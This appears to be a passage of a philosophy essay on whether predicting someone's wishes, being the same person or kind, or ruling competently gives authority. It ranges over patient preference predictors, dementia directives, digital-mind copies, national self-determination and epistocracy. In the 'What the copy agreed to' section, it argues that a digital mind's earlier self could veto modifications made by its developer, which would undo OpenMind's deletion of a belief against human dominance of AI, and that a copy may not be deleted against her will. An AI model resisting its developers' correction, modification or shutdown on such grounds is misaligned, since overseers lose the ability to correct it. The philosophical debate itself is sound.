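Raz's defenders can reply that he never treated normal justification as enough by itself, and that spending one's own savings may be a matter for independent choice. They can also deny that he argues from the usefulness of believing in an authority. He argues that if someone's directives reliably match what you ought to do, ignoring them makes you likely to do something you ought not to. If the sailor ignores the pilot and hits a fishing boat, its owner can hold her to account.

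This reply works well in the sailor's case because she already had a duty not to hit other people's boats. But the client's reasons concerned only her own money, so her mistake gave nobody grounds for complaint. Most predictions of what a person wants concern private matters like the client's, and Darwall's objection seems right in those cases.

Raz's theory is also unclear about what the subject must know. Kirby asks whether it implicitly requires her to reliably believe that the supposed authority meets the other conditions. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) finds that Raz's reply to an earlier counterexample from Darwall seems to depend on two principles about knowledge. Without a requirement of this kind, a stranger who had secretly built an excellent model of my preferences could have authority over me before I had heard of him. Such a requirement would mean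 that he first had to show me his record, and I had to judge whether it was good enough.

### Consent that nobody gave

A predictor might claim to have his subject's consent on the grounds that she would have given it if asked. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected this kind of reasoning in a 1973 article on Rawls, where he wrote that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Rawls had derived principles of justice from an agreement people would make if they did not know their own place in society.

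He gave the example of a man who owns a painting and does not know its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100, but nobody made him an offer. On Tuesday he discovers that it is worth far more. A buyer cannot go to court on Wednesday and demand the painting for $100, even if he can prove that the owner would have accepted that price on Monday.

Even if the buyer correctly predicts that the owner would have sold him the painting, he has no right to it without a sale. In Hohfeld's terms, the owner has a power to transfer the painting, and evidence that he would have used that power does not transfer anything. Dworkin accepted that imagining an agreement can help us see that certain terms are fair. Their fairness is then a reason to accept them, whether or not anyone has imagined the agreement.

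### How well relatives predict

Medicine has the best evidence on predicting other people's choices, because doctors often have to treat patients who cannot say what they want. In many legal systems, a relative or other surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. More accurate predictions help answer the question but do not help justify the moral claim.

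In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed studies of surrogates and found that they predicted patients' wishes correctly about 68 per cent of the time. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the review combined 16 studies, with 151 hypothetical scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in each scenario, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers. The figure measures agreement about imagined illnesses, since researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate guessed correctly.

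Later work has found similar results. A table in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) gives agreement between 33 and 100 per cent, with a median of 71. The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict better after discussing the patient's wishes. In a 1994 study from that table, surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate, but *I Wish I Knew* (2025) cites evidence that earlier conversations may make little difference.

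A high overall score can also hide a failure to identify patients who disagree with the majority. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a hypothetical stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

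### Programs that predict patients' wishes

Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014 to help surrogates make better decisions. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and the treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would find correlations between these characteristics and treatment preferences, and a hospital could then enter an unconscious patient's details to estimate what she would choose.

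Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, suggested predicting a patient's choices from information about her rather than about people like her. They would train a large language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, on material such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The model's output might then include a reason for the prediction, such as an email in which she said how sad it was that a friend's father could no longer speak after a stroke.

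Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, tested a simpler system on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on information a hospital would probably have, and a third on more detailed information about individual preferences. All three were better than the participants' partners at predicting whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was 70.6 per cent accurate, but around 65 per cent of older Swiss people say they want resuscitation, so a program that always answered yes might come fairly close.

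*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (2026) tested how well the language model GPT-4 could predict patients' choices between two cancer treatments. It was right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The 50 patients in the test were synthetic, with answers the researchers generated from those of real patients, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the model would predict real patients' choices.

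Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), are still building their own version. They are encouraged by the work of researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and simulated each of them. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85 per cent as well as people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that 85 per cent accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the survey did not ask about ventilators, and the simulations' 85 per cent is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a simulation that does 85 per cent as well matches only 68 per cent of them, which is no better than the relatives in the 2006 review.

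### Objections from autonomy

Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that predicting a patient's wishes from her demographic group may fail to respect her. He compared this to a legal puzzle in which a blue bus kills a man. Even if one company owns 99 per cent of the town's blue buses, many lawyers think this statistic is not enough to hold the company liable, because the figure would be the same whatever the company's drivers did that day. A patient may likewise say that she forms her wishes for her own reasons, not because she is a married graduate of sixty.

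Defenders of predictors reply that a correlation does not have to be causal. They add that a court can dismiss the case against the bus company, but a doctor has to choose, even if the choice is to let the patient die. Doctors can combine the statistics with what the patient's family knows, and if she has no family, the statistics may be the only evidence available. The personalised predictor answers part of Sharadin's objection because it uses what the patient wrote and did.

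Accurate prediction does not answer the objection in Mainz (2022), *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*. A person can have preferences about how others use her preferences, and she may not want a program to predict her choice, even correctly. Advance consent would resolve this for many people. In a 2016 survey by Wendler and colleagues, nearly 80 per cent of patients wanted doctors to use a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. But 54 per cent wanted their families just to receive the prediction, and only 7 per cent wanted doctors to follow it over the family's objections. Most apparently wanted better advice for the people who would decide.

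Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that giving someone the "right" treatment is not the same as respecting her autonomy. If it were, a doctor could secretly give a competent patient a placebo whenever the doctor reasonably thought she would have wanted it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that a competent patient's present choice has clear priority, and that her inferred values matter only when she can no longer choose. They think following those values is then a way to respect the autonomy she used to have.

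This is a reasonable reply, and anyone who makes it accepts that accuracy alone doesn't give authority. The program might be just as accurate the day before the patient loses consciousness as the day after, but doctors may not use it to overrule her while she is still conscious.

In reply to another objection, Earp and colleagues now say that their predictor should aim at the patient's deeper values rather than the choice she would have made. They do not think doctors should withhold an injection from an unconscious patient because a morbid fear of needles would have led her to refuse it. This may well be right, but it replaces a prediction of what she would choose with a judgement about which of her wishes should count. That judgement is also much harder to test, because researchers can compare predicted choices with the choices people make on a questionnaire, but they have no similar record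 of anyone's deeper values.

In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that if a predictor became accurate enough, surrogates and doctors might have a moral or legal obligation to follow it, even when they thought another choice would be better for the patient. That obligation would come from the rule that surrogates must choose as the patient would have chosen. The program's prediction would be the best evidence of what the rule required, but people made the rule and could change it.

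### A hundred patients

In a hypothetical group of 100 unconscious patients, each would accept or refuse a ventilator if she could speak. Their relatives guess right for 68 of them, the same rate as in the 2006 review. A predictor much better than any that exists is right for 90.

| Whose guess the doctors follow | Patients who get what they would have chosen | Patients who do not | Patients who made the choice |
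|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| Predictor | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Perfect predictor | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With the predictor, 22 more patients get what they would have chosen, which is a very strong reason to use it. But relatives would sometimes be right when the predictor was wrong. If the predictor and the relatives made their mistakes independently, they would disagree about roughly 36 patients. The predictor would be right in about 29 of these cases and the relatives in about 7. One of the 7 might be a man who changed his mind about ventilators after visiting a friend in hospital last week, and told only his daughter. So doctors have good reason to ask relatives what they know, even if the predictor is better on average.

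Now suppose that the predictor is perfect and the 100 patients are awake and able to decide about an operation. A surgeon could operate on everyone who would say yes, without asking them, and no patient would get an operation she would have refused. But each patient has a claim against being cut open, which she has the power to waive. The surgeon wrongs the patients she operates on because they have not waived this claim, even though she knows they would.

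Someone who thinks that consent matters only for its results will ask what these patients have lost. They have lost the chance to refuse, even if none of them would have used it, and the chance to ask questions first or change their minds after agreeing. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. A perfect predictor would foresee these changes, but the patients would have to trust the surgeon to consult it again before operating.

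There may also be no definite choice to predict, because some people have no preference until they have talked a decision through, and what they then choose may depend on how the doctor describes the risks. Even when there is one, telling a patient the program's prediction might lead her to do the opposite. In politics, we also don't think a correct forecast can replace a vote. If a town cancelled an election because a perfect poll showed that the mayor would win, she would stay in office without having been elected to the new term.

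### Patients who cannot choose

We have much more reason to follow a prediction when the person cannot choose at all. If a woman is in a coma and will not wake before the doctors have to act, they cannot get her permission, so following a prediction does not take a choice away from her. Someone else has to decide, and the decision will better reflect her values if that person knows what she would have wanted. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) says that AI must not replace a patient's own current account when she can take part. If the woman in the coma is likely to wake tomorrow and the decision can wait until then, the doctors should ask her.

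Even when a patient cannot choose for herself, the person who best predicts her choices does not automatically get to decide for her. Suppose she has appointed her sister to make her medical decisions, but her former husband knows her views on ventilators much better. The sister should listen to him, and she would be failing in her duty if she ignored good evidence because she disliked him. But he cannot order the doctors to switch off the ventilator, because the authority to decide comes from the appointment. His knowledge helps the sister use that authority properly. A burglar who had read all the patient's diaries might know even more than the husband, and his evidence could be useful too, but it would not give him the authority to decide.

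The case for prediction is weaker still for someone who has never been able to form a view about medical treatment. A newborn baby, unlike an adult in a coma, has no past choices, letters or conversations to predict from. To ask what she would choose if she could reason, we would first have to decide what sort of person to imagine her as. Her parents and doctors do better to ask which treatment would give her the best chance of a good life with the least pain.

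## Identity: whether being the same, or the same kind, gives authority

Unlike a newborn, an adult who loses the ability to choose has usually left plenty of evidence of what she wanted, sometimes including written orders. A woman of sixty might sign a document refusing antibiotics if she ever develops dementia, because she would hate to live that way. If doctors follow it fifteen years later, they can say that nobody else is ruling her, since she gave the orders herself.

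People also appeal to identity in looser senses. The original of a digital mind might claim to command its copies, and a government might claim authority over people across the border who share its language or ancestry. But if I am the same person as you, or your kin, then you are also the same person as me, or my kin, whereas authority usually holds in only one direction. So sameness cannot by itself settle which of us should give the orders.

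### Margo's instructions

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes how she painted the same picture every day, read a mystery novel in no particular order and seemed unable to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo, while still well, had signed an advance directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin thought doctors should follow such a directive even though she was enjoying her life, and he gave two arguments for this.

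Dworkin's first argument is about autonomy. He thinks we let people make their own choices because we respect their capacity to live by their own sense of what matters. He rejects the explanation that people know best what is good for them, because smokers often don't and we let them smoke anyway. Margo has lost the capacity to live by her own sense of what matters, so on his view we respect her autonomy by following the last decision she made while she had it.

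The other argument is about Margo's own good. Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, such as Margo's interest in enjoying her painting, from critical interests, interests in having what one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates critical interests with a sailor who cares about his wooden boat. Even after he dies, it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake. Dworkin thinks Margo likewise still has an interest in not ending her life with dementia, although she no longer understands that interest.

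Both arguments assume that the woman who signed the directive and the woman who paints are the same person. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) observed that we can consider someone with dementia as she is now or in the light of her whole life. He thought personal identity survives dementia.

### Dresser and Jaworska

The law professor Rebecca Dresser objected in 1986 that doctors have to decide what happens to the patient from now on. She added that it is unfortunate if the patient's past wishes went unfulfilled, but no treatment can change the past. The sailor's boat is a fair reply, since it shows that we can sometimes still act for the sake of a past wish. But nobody suffers when we preserve the boat, whereas Margo would lose a life she enjoys.

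Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argued that if a patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it, doctors should sometimes disregard her directive to hasten death. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, added that our duties to protect people with disabilities also limit how far a directive should control their care.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska disputed Dworkin's view of what such patients have lost. A woman who once valued her independence most may now be too confused to plan a visit to her daughter, but still care deeply about her family. Jaworska thinks this is enough to give her present values authority, and that a surrogate should help her live by them. Valuing something is more than wanting it. People who value something think they are right to value it, their self-respect depends on it, and it matters to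 them apart from any experience they get from it. A patient may only want the biscuit she asks for, but she values kindness if she would be ashamed of being unkind to her neighbour.

Carter suggests that Dworkin could reply by comparing dementia to a hallucinogenic drug, since both alter the mind. If I announced strange new values after taking the drug, nobody would think they were really mine. But the drug wears off, and I can then disown what I said, while Margo will never return to her old values. Carter objects that Dworkin expects too much unity from a life. Illness and tragedy upset people's plans, and healthy people also stop caring about things that once seemed central to them. Carter concludes that if a painless treatment would save someone as contented as Margo, doctors should give it despite her directive.

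### When an earlier self can bind a later one

Self-binding is the most convincing claim to authority from identity. Margo had the right to refuse treatment when she was well, so she needed no new right over anyone else to refuse it in advance. Ordinary life also depends on people being able to bind themselves. A tenant who signs a lease in March owes rent in June, however she feels by then.

But the tenant owes the rent to her landlord, who can release her. If a decision concerns only herself, a competent adult can cancel her earlier instructions, so her earlier self has no authority over her while she can still decide. Binding herself in advance works best for times when she temporarily can't decide. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be let go. They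 are right to obey the earlier order because he will soon recover his judgement and be glad they did.

The case for following a directive is also convincing if the patient becomes permanently unconscious, because she then has no present wishes or pleasures that could conflict with it. Margo, who has dementia, has both, and she will not recover and be grateful that others followed her directive. She also signed it without knowing what dementia would be like for her. A program that predicts patients' wishes could not settle the matter, since someone would first have to decide whether it should predict the wishes she had before dementia or the ones she has now.

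If Margo is one person throughout her life, her present pleasures are as much hers as her old convictions were. Dworkin therefore needs a reason other than identity to put the convictions first, and he appeals to the greater abilities she had when she formed them. So the earlier Margo's authority comes mainly from those abilities, and identity explains only why that authority extends to this patient rather than another.

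Some philosophers think that in severe dementia one individual stops existing and another is left in the same body. The directive would then be one individual's order about another. In *Deciding for Others* (1990), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock accepted that nobody may control a successor who is still a person. But they thought the earlier self has "something like a property right" over a successor who is not a person, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this controversial because the successor may be conscious. A corpse has no claims that cremation could violate, but Margo can be frightened or in pain, and she would lose her remaining happy years if the directive were followed.

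### Parfit on ties that weaken

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is how far two people are connected psychologically, by memories, intentions, beliefs and character, rather than whether they are strictly identical. These connections come in degrees. A woman of seventy usually has much more in common with herself at sixty-nine than with herself at fifteen.

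In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a large estate and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears that he will become more conservative, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He does ask in middle age, and Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that she had made her promise to the young man and that the middle-aged man cannot release her from it.

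The weak connection between the two men also helps the older one, because if he is almost a different person, it is harder to see why the young man should have been able to give away his land. Parfit drew a related conclusion about a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares what this will do to him in old age. If the boy is only weakly connected to the old man he will become, he is doing something close to harming someone else. As the connection weakens, the earlier self has less authority over the later one and stronger duties to him.

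Advance directives face a serious problem because a patient's connection to the earlier self who signed the directive weakens as dementia progresses. In early dementia she can still speak for herself. Her doctors need the directive most in late dementia, when that connection is weakest.

Jeff McMahan also thinks people should care less about their future selves as their connections to those selves weaken. But he sides with the earlier self if the later one is no longer a person, because the earlier self was rational and her interests belong to the longer, more unified part of the life. Jaworska disagrees when the later self has more at stake. For example, if Margo had refused treatment mainly to avoid awkward dealings with relatives she didn't much like, this would be a poor reason to let her die now. Jaworska thinks even a serious wish to keep one's life story intact can matter less than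 the present patient's survival, since a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well.

### Two Emmas

Suppose Emma, OpenMind's emulation of a human brain, copies herself at noon. One Emma stays on the old computer and another wakes on a new one. The Emma on the old computer says that the new Emma belongs to her, because she paid for the new machine and pressed the button. But the new Emma remembers doing both. Whatever Emma did before noon is part of both their pasts, so neither can use it to claim authority over the other.

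If a mind stays with its hardware, then only the Emma on the old computer pressed the button. This would make her the other Emma's maker, but making a being does not give ownership of it. Identical twins begin as a single embryo, and nobody thinks one twin could own the other, even if we could tell which had stayed in the original position in the womb.

Bostrom and Shulman compare related copies of an AI to the earlier and later stages of a human life, and suggest that the copies may still have collective rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation. If Emma borrowed £1,000 on Sunday, the lender should be able to recover it from the two Emmas, but only once. If the new Emma commits fraud on Tuesday, the other has done nothing wrong, but she might have to help repay the victim if they run a business together. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University,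 made a similar distinction in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A parent may have to pay for a window her child broke, even if she is not to blame.

Sharing a business gives each Emma a say in running it, but no right to command the other. Sebo thinks even the different sides of one person owe each other a fair compromise when they disagree. The two Emmas, who can pursue separate lives, presumably owe each other at least as much.

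### What the copy agreed to

Emma may have agreed before noon that her copy would do some work. The Cold Takes blog post *Imagining yourself as a digital person* describes temporary copies that finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, run very slowly to save money. Someone could also make hundreds of copies to try different ways of solving a problem and keep only the most successful.

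The new Emma remembers agreeing to the work, which is a much better reason to hold her to it than parents could give a child who never agreed to be born. But it matters whom she made the agreement with. If she promised a client a set of accounts by Friday, the client has a claim to them, and the two Emmas must make sure one of them does the work. If she only made a plan in her own head, the Emma on the old computer has no more right to enforce it than the Emma on the new one has to cancel it. She may also have agreed only because she assumed she would wake up on the old computer, in which case she was committing someone else to the work.

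Agreeing to work until Friday is also different from agreeing to be deleted on Friday. By then the copy has memories of her own and may badly want to live. A patient who has signed a consent form can still withdraw it on the way to the operating theatre, and a worker can usually resign, even if she then owes compensation. Emma's earlier consent could make the copy responsible for some of the costs of backing out, but it could not justify deleting her against her will.

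Bostrom and Shulman raise a different problem with consent. An unusually compliant mind might copy itself to meet the demand for compliant workers, creating a huge exploited underclass. Each worker might sincerely agree to bad conditions, but only because employers had found one mind that would agree and paid for copies of it.

They also suggest giving earlier versions of a mind some authority. A saved earlier state could observe the effects of a later modification and then approve or veto it. This would have protected Emma when OpenMind deleted her belief that humans should not dominate AI systems. The veto is also better than Margo's directive in one way, because the earlier mind can see the result instead of guessing at it years ahead. But if Emma gave up a belief after thinking about it for years, an earlier version of her should not be able to restore it. The veto makes most sense as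 a check on changes that others make to her.

### A thousand copies at the polls

Suppose someone copies a digital mind 1,000 times and houses the copies on a computer in a town with 900 voters. The original lives elsewhere. The copies can think, suffer and understand an election as well as anyone else in the town. The town could give each copy a vote, or give them one vote to share because they all come from one original.

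| | One vote per copy | One vote per original |
|---|---|---|
| Votes held by the 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Votes held by the copies together | 1,000 | 1 |
| Votes needed for a majority | 951 of 1,900 | 451 of 901 |
| The copies' share of the vote | 52.6 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| Each copy's moral standing | Same as the original's | Same as the original's |

If each copy had a vote, the copies would win every election unless at least 50 of them sided with the other residents. Whoever made them could have decided the result in advance by choosing which mind to copy. If the copies shared one vote, they would almost never change the result.

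The last row is the same in both columns because a copy can suffer as much as the original, however many other copies there are. As Sebo told 80,000 Hours, nobody thinks a child matters less because she has a twin. Suppose the residents vote on whether to save money by letting the computer overheat, which would leave all 1,000 copies in pain for a day. If the copies shared one vote, the proposal could pass by 900 to 1, but their suffering would be just as bad as if they each had a vote. If they did each have a vote, they could decide by 1,000 to 900 to evict the other residents and install more computers in their homes. The voting rule affects who can block each proposal, but both proposals are wrong under either rule.

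Bostrom and Shulman think that if people could create huge numbers of minds loyal to a chosen cause, a democracy would have to change its rule of one vote per person or control who may create such minds. Sebo worries that changing the rule would disenfranchise individuals who did not choose how they came to exist. He also thinks the answer depends on what voting is for. The thousandth identical opinion adds little if the aim is to collect different points of view, but it counts as much as the first if the aim is to count what everyone wants.

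Regulating the creation of copies is better if there is still time, since it takes no vote from anyone who exists. Once the copies live in the town, one shared vote might be tolerable for a week, while they still agree about nearly everything. After ten years they would have different jobs, friends and opinions, and sharing a vote would be very unfair. The town could increase their share of the vote as they grew apart, much as countries make immigrants wait before they can vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also cite differences in personal identity as a reason not to treat artificial and human persons identically. But even if the copies had to share a vote, the original would have no right to cast it for them.

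### Nations that want to govern themselves

People who share a nationality are much less alike than two Emmas, but far more people have claimed authority based on shared nationality. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz defended one version of this claim in *National Self-Determination* (1990). They wrote about what they called encompassing groups, whose shared culture shapes many parts of their members' lives, including language, work, food, festivals and family life. People usually belong to such a group because they grew up in it and other members recognise them, and belonging is an important part of how they see themselves.

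Margalit and Raz argued that people's well-being depends partly on whether their group prospers and whether others respect it. If a government bans a people's language in schools and mocks their customs, even those who escape direct mistreatment may lose some of their self-respect. A group may need to govern itself to prevent this, and Margalit and Raz thought its members were generally the best judges of that need. They therefore argued that a group has a right to decide whether its territory should be self-governing if it forms a substantial majority there and the wish for self-government is widespread and lasting. The new state must also be likely to respect the basic interests of everyone living in it, including minorities.

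On this argument, a common culture matters because of what it does for the people who share it, so two groups with equally old languages could have different claims. One might flourish with its own schools and a regional parliament, while the other might need a state because its neighbours had repeatedly persecuted it. The argument is weakest in giving a group the right to judge its own case. If a rich region says it needs independence to protect its culture but mainly wants to stop paying taxes to a poorer one, Margalit and Raz would say it is using the right for the wrong reason, but it is hard to say who could enforce that restriction.

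Allen Buchanan developed a stricter test in *Secession* (1991) and later work. On his remedial theory, a group has a general right to leave a state only if it has suffered serious injustice and has no lesser remedy. The injustice may be large-scale violation of human rights or the unjust seizure of the group's territory. Buchanan later added a third ground, a state's persistent violation of an agreement to give a region autonomy. The theory clearly covers Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940. Groups without such a grievance can still leave if the state agrees. Britain, for example, agreed to let Scotland leave if it voted for independence in 2014.

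Buchanan limits the right to secede to cases of serious injustice mainly because of the effect on governments. If any nation with its own region could leave, a government would have a motive to deny regions their own parliaments, in case these led to new states. If only serious injustice gives a right to leave, governments can keep their territory by treating people well. Critics reply that under his theory, a people who have peacefully wanted independence for a century must wait until somebody abuses them. Common ancestry is irrelevant in the theory, so a persecuted region with five languages could have a right to secede that a contented region with one language lacks.

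### Kin across the border

Suppose most people in a valley speak the language of the country next door. Margalit and Raz might let them decide their own future, and Buchanan would ask whether their present government has seriously wronged them. Neither theory gives the neighbouring country a right to rule the valley. The valley's people could ask to join that country, and it could accept, but sharing their language does not entitle it to decide for them. If a shared language gave a right to rule, the valley would have an equal claim to rule the neighbouring country.

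On 21 February 2022, Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine, Donetsk and Luhansk, as independent states. In a speech that day, Vladimir Putin described Ukrainians as tied to Russians by blood and family. Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, objected at the United Nations Security Council that night. He said that officials in London, Paris and Lisbon had drawn Africa's borders with no regard for the nations they divided, so every African country has kin living across its borders (Kimani 2022, *Amb. Martin Kimani's full speech on Russia-Ukraine tension*). If the new states had insisted on ethnic unity at independence, he said, they would still be fighting bloody wars. Instead, he said, they agreed to keep the borders they inherited and to seek closer ties across them. He also warned against stirring up "the embers of dead empires" (Michigan Public 2022).

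Kimani called people's wish to join their kin normal and understandable, but rejected the use of force to satisfy it. He also criticised other powerful states, including members of the Security Council, for breaking international law. His argument is mainly about peace, and it is strong because nearly every state has some group with relatives in a neighbouring state.

Horn Observers' *The Kenyan UN ambassador's Ukraine speech does not deserve praise* (2022) agreed with Kimani in condemning Russia but objected that he seemed to embrace the colonial legacy in Africa. Kenya's history gives this objection some support. In 1962 a British commission found that most Somalis in the north of the colony wanted to join Somalia. Britain kept the region in Kenya, which then fought a Somali rebellion there for several years. Margalit and Raz's argument would have given these Somalis a good case for at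 least a vote on their future. Kimani's argument explains why Somalia should not have taken the region by force, but not why Kenya was entitled to keep it against the wishes of most people there.

Russia first presented its action as support for the independence of the peoples of Donetsk and Luhansk, which is at least the right kind of claim. Seven months later it annexed the two regions and two others, after votes held under military occupation. Any right to self-government would have belonged to the people of Donetsk and Luhansk, including those who had fled, and they could have used it to reject rule by Russia as well as by Ukraine.

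Belonging to the same species is an even wider form of kinship. The Great Ape Project's supporters cited apes' closeness to humans as a reason to give apes rights, but that closeness would be a poor reason to let humans govern them. Being of the same kind can still help one being represent another. If Emma needed a lawyer, another emulation might understand better than any human what it is like to have one's beliefs deleted, which would be a good reason for Emma to choose it.

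## Competence: whether ruling better makes rule legitimate

Emma might well choose a human barrister who had won every case of this kind over an emulation who understood her. Skill is a good reason to hire someone, and many people have thought it is also a reason to let someone rule. On this view, whoever would govern people better than they govern themselves may do so, by force if necessary.

A more modest and much more plausible claim is that a being needs some minimum competence to govern itself. A two-year-old can't run her own life, whoever else is around. But her incapacity doesn't determine which adult should run it for her, and a woman who manages her own affairs tolerably well doesn't lose the right to do so because her neighbour is cleverer.

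### Pilots, foremen and bankers

In *The Republic*, Plato describes a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than the crew but slightly deaf, short-sighted and poor at navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, and each claims the right to, although none has learned how. They would dismiss a real pilot, who has studied the winds, as a useless star-gazer. Plato thinks cities treat philosophers the same way.

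The comparison works best if everyone on board wants to reach the same port. A pilot can know how to sail to Corinth without knowing whether the passengers should go there or to Athens. Plato thought philosophers know both what is worth aiming at and how to achieve it. His argument therefore requires experts on how to live, who are much harder to identify than experts on sailing.

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, wanted nearly every adult to have a vote, but thought some should have more than one. If two people own a business together and disagree about it, one of them has to give way, and he thought it should be the one with the worse judgement. He suggested two or more votes for foremen, bankers, graduates and members of the professions, perhaps after three years in the job. Poor people could earn the extra votes by passing an examination. But he thought the educated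 must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else.

*The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues, against many interpreters, that Mill wanted plural voting to be permanent. Mill calls equal voting wrong in principle because it teaches citizens that ignorance deserves as much power as knowledge. But he applied this argument only to shared concerns. In a matter that affects only one adult, he thought she could follow her own opinion, and that nobody had authority over her just because they were wiser.

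### A right to a competent jury

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, starts with the people subject to power. He imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, another that convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and a third that convicts a man for being a Muslim. None of these verdicts would bind the defendant, even if he happened to be guilty. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to take someone's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter her prospects significantly, through an incompetent decision or a decision by incompetent people. He calls this the competence principle.

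Elections can lead to wars and depressions, so Brennan thinks the principle applies to voters too. He would require people to pass an exam on basic social science and facts about the candidates before voting, and suggests trying it first in one state, such as New Hampshire. He admits that excluding people may be unjust, but thinks it is less unjust than letting incompetent voters decide.

The comparison with juries is good but incomplete. A dismissed juror loses nothing, whereas a citizen who failed Brennan's examination would still have to obey the laws that others made. Brennan would reply that a vote would give her power over her neighbours as well as herself, and that nobody has a basic right to power over other people. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* raises a more practical objection, that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision. People who know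 a lot of economics can still vote out of spite.

Even if Brennan's principle is correct, it only disqualifies bad rulers. He says himself that it leaves open whether we should have rulers at all, and on what grounds. In Hohfeld's terms, citizens have a claim against incompetent rule, but this gives nobody else the power to rule them. Similarly, if a judge throws out a verdict because the jury was asleep, a law professor in the public gallery does not gain the authority to deliver a new one.

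In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), the American philosopher Richard Arneson argues that political procedures are justified by their results, including how well they protect people's rights. He expects democracy to do better than its rivals in modern conditions, but thinks we should choose another system if it would reliably do better. This view explains why we don't pick governments by tossing a coin, even though a coin toss is perfectly fair.

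The view that ruling better makes rule legitimate seems to allow too much. Suppose a foreign government bribes a country's ministers to pass laws that its own experts have drafted, and these are slightly better than the laws the ministers would have written. Citizens who found out would be angry, even if they learned that the laws were good. Arneson could correctly reply that secret foreign rule nearly always turns out badly, but the citizens would still have a complaint in the rare case where it turned out well.

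### "What makes you boss?"

In a 2006 online debate in Cato Unbound, the philosopher David Estlund considered whether economists or graduates should have more votes because they may know best. He called this reasoning the "expert/boss fallacy" and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* that majorities also boss people about without knowing better, for example by imposing tariffs on consumers. Estlund accepted in *On Bosses* that majorities are bosses too. He meant only that expertise by itself does not answer his question, not that nobody could answer it.

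A patient gives her surgeon the right to operate by agreeing to the operation. But Estlund observes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most of us never consented to our governments, so their authority needs some other basis. He thinks expertise cannot provide it because political authority requires a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. In *Why Not Epistocracy*, he explains that a mistaken view can still be qualified, whereas a demand to be king, or a fear that the law gives too much power to the fairies, may not be. If the pope really did know best how to govern, someone who doubted it would be wrong but not crazy or vicious, so his wisdom could not justify his rule to her.

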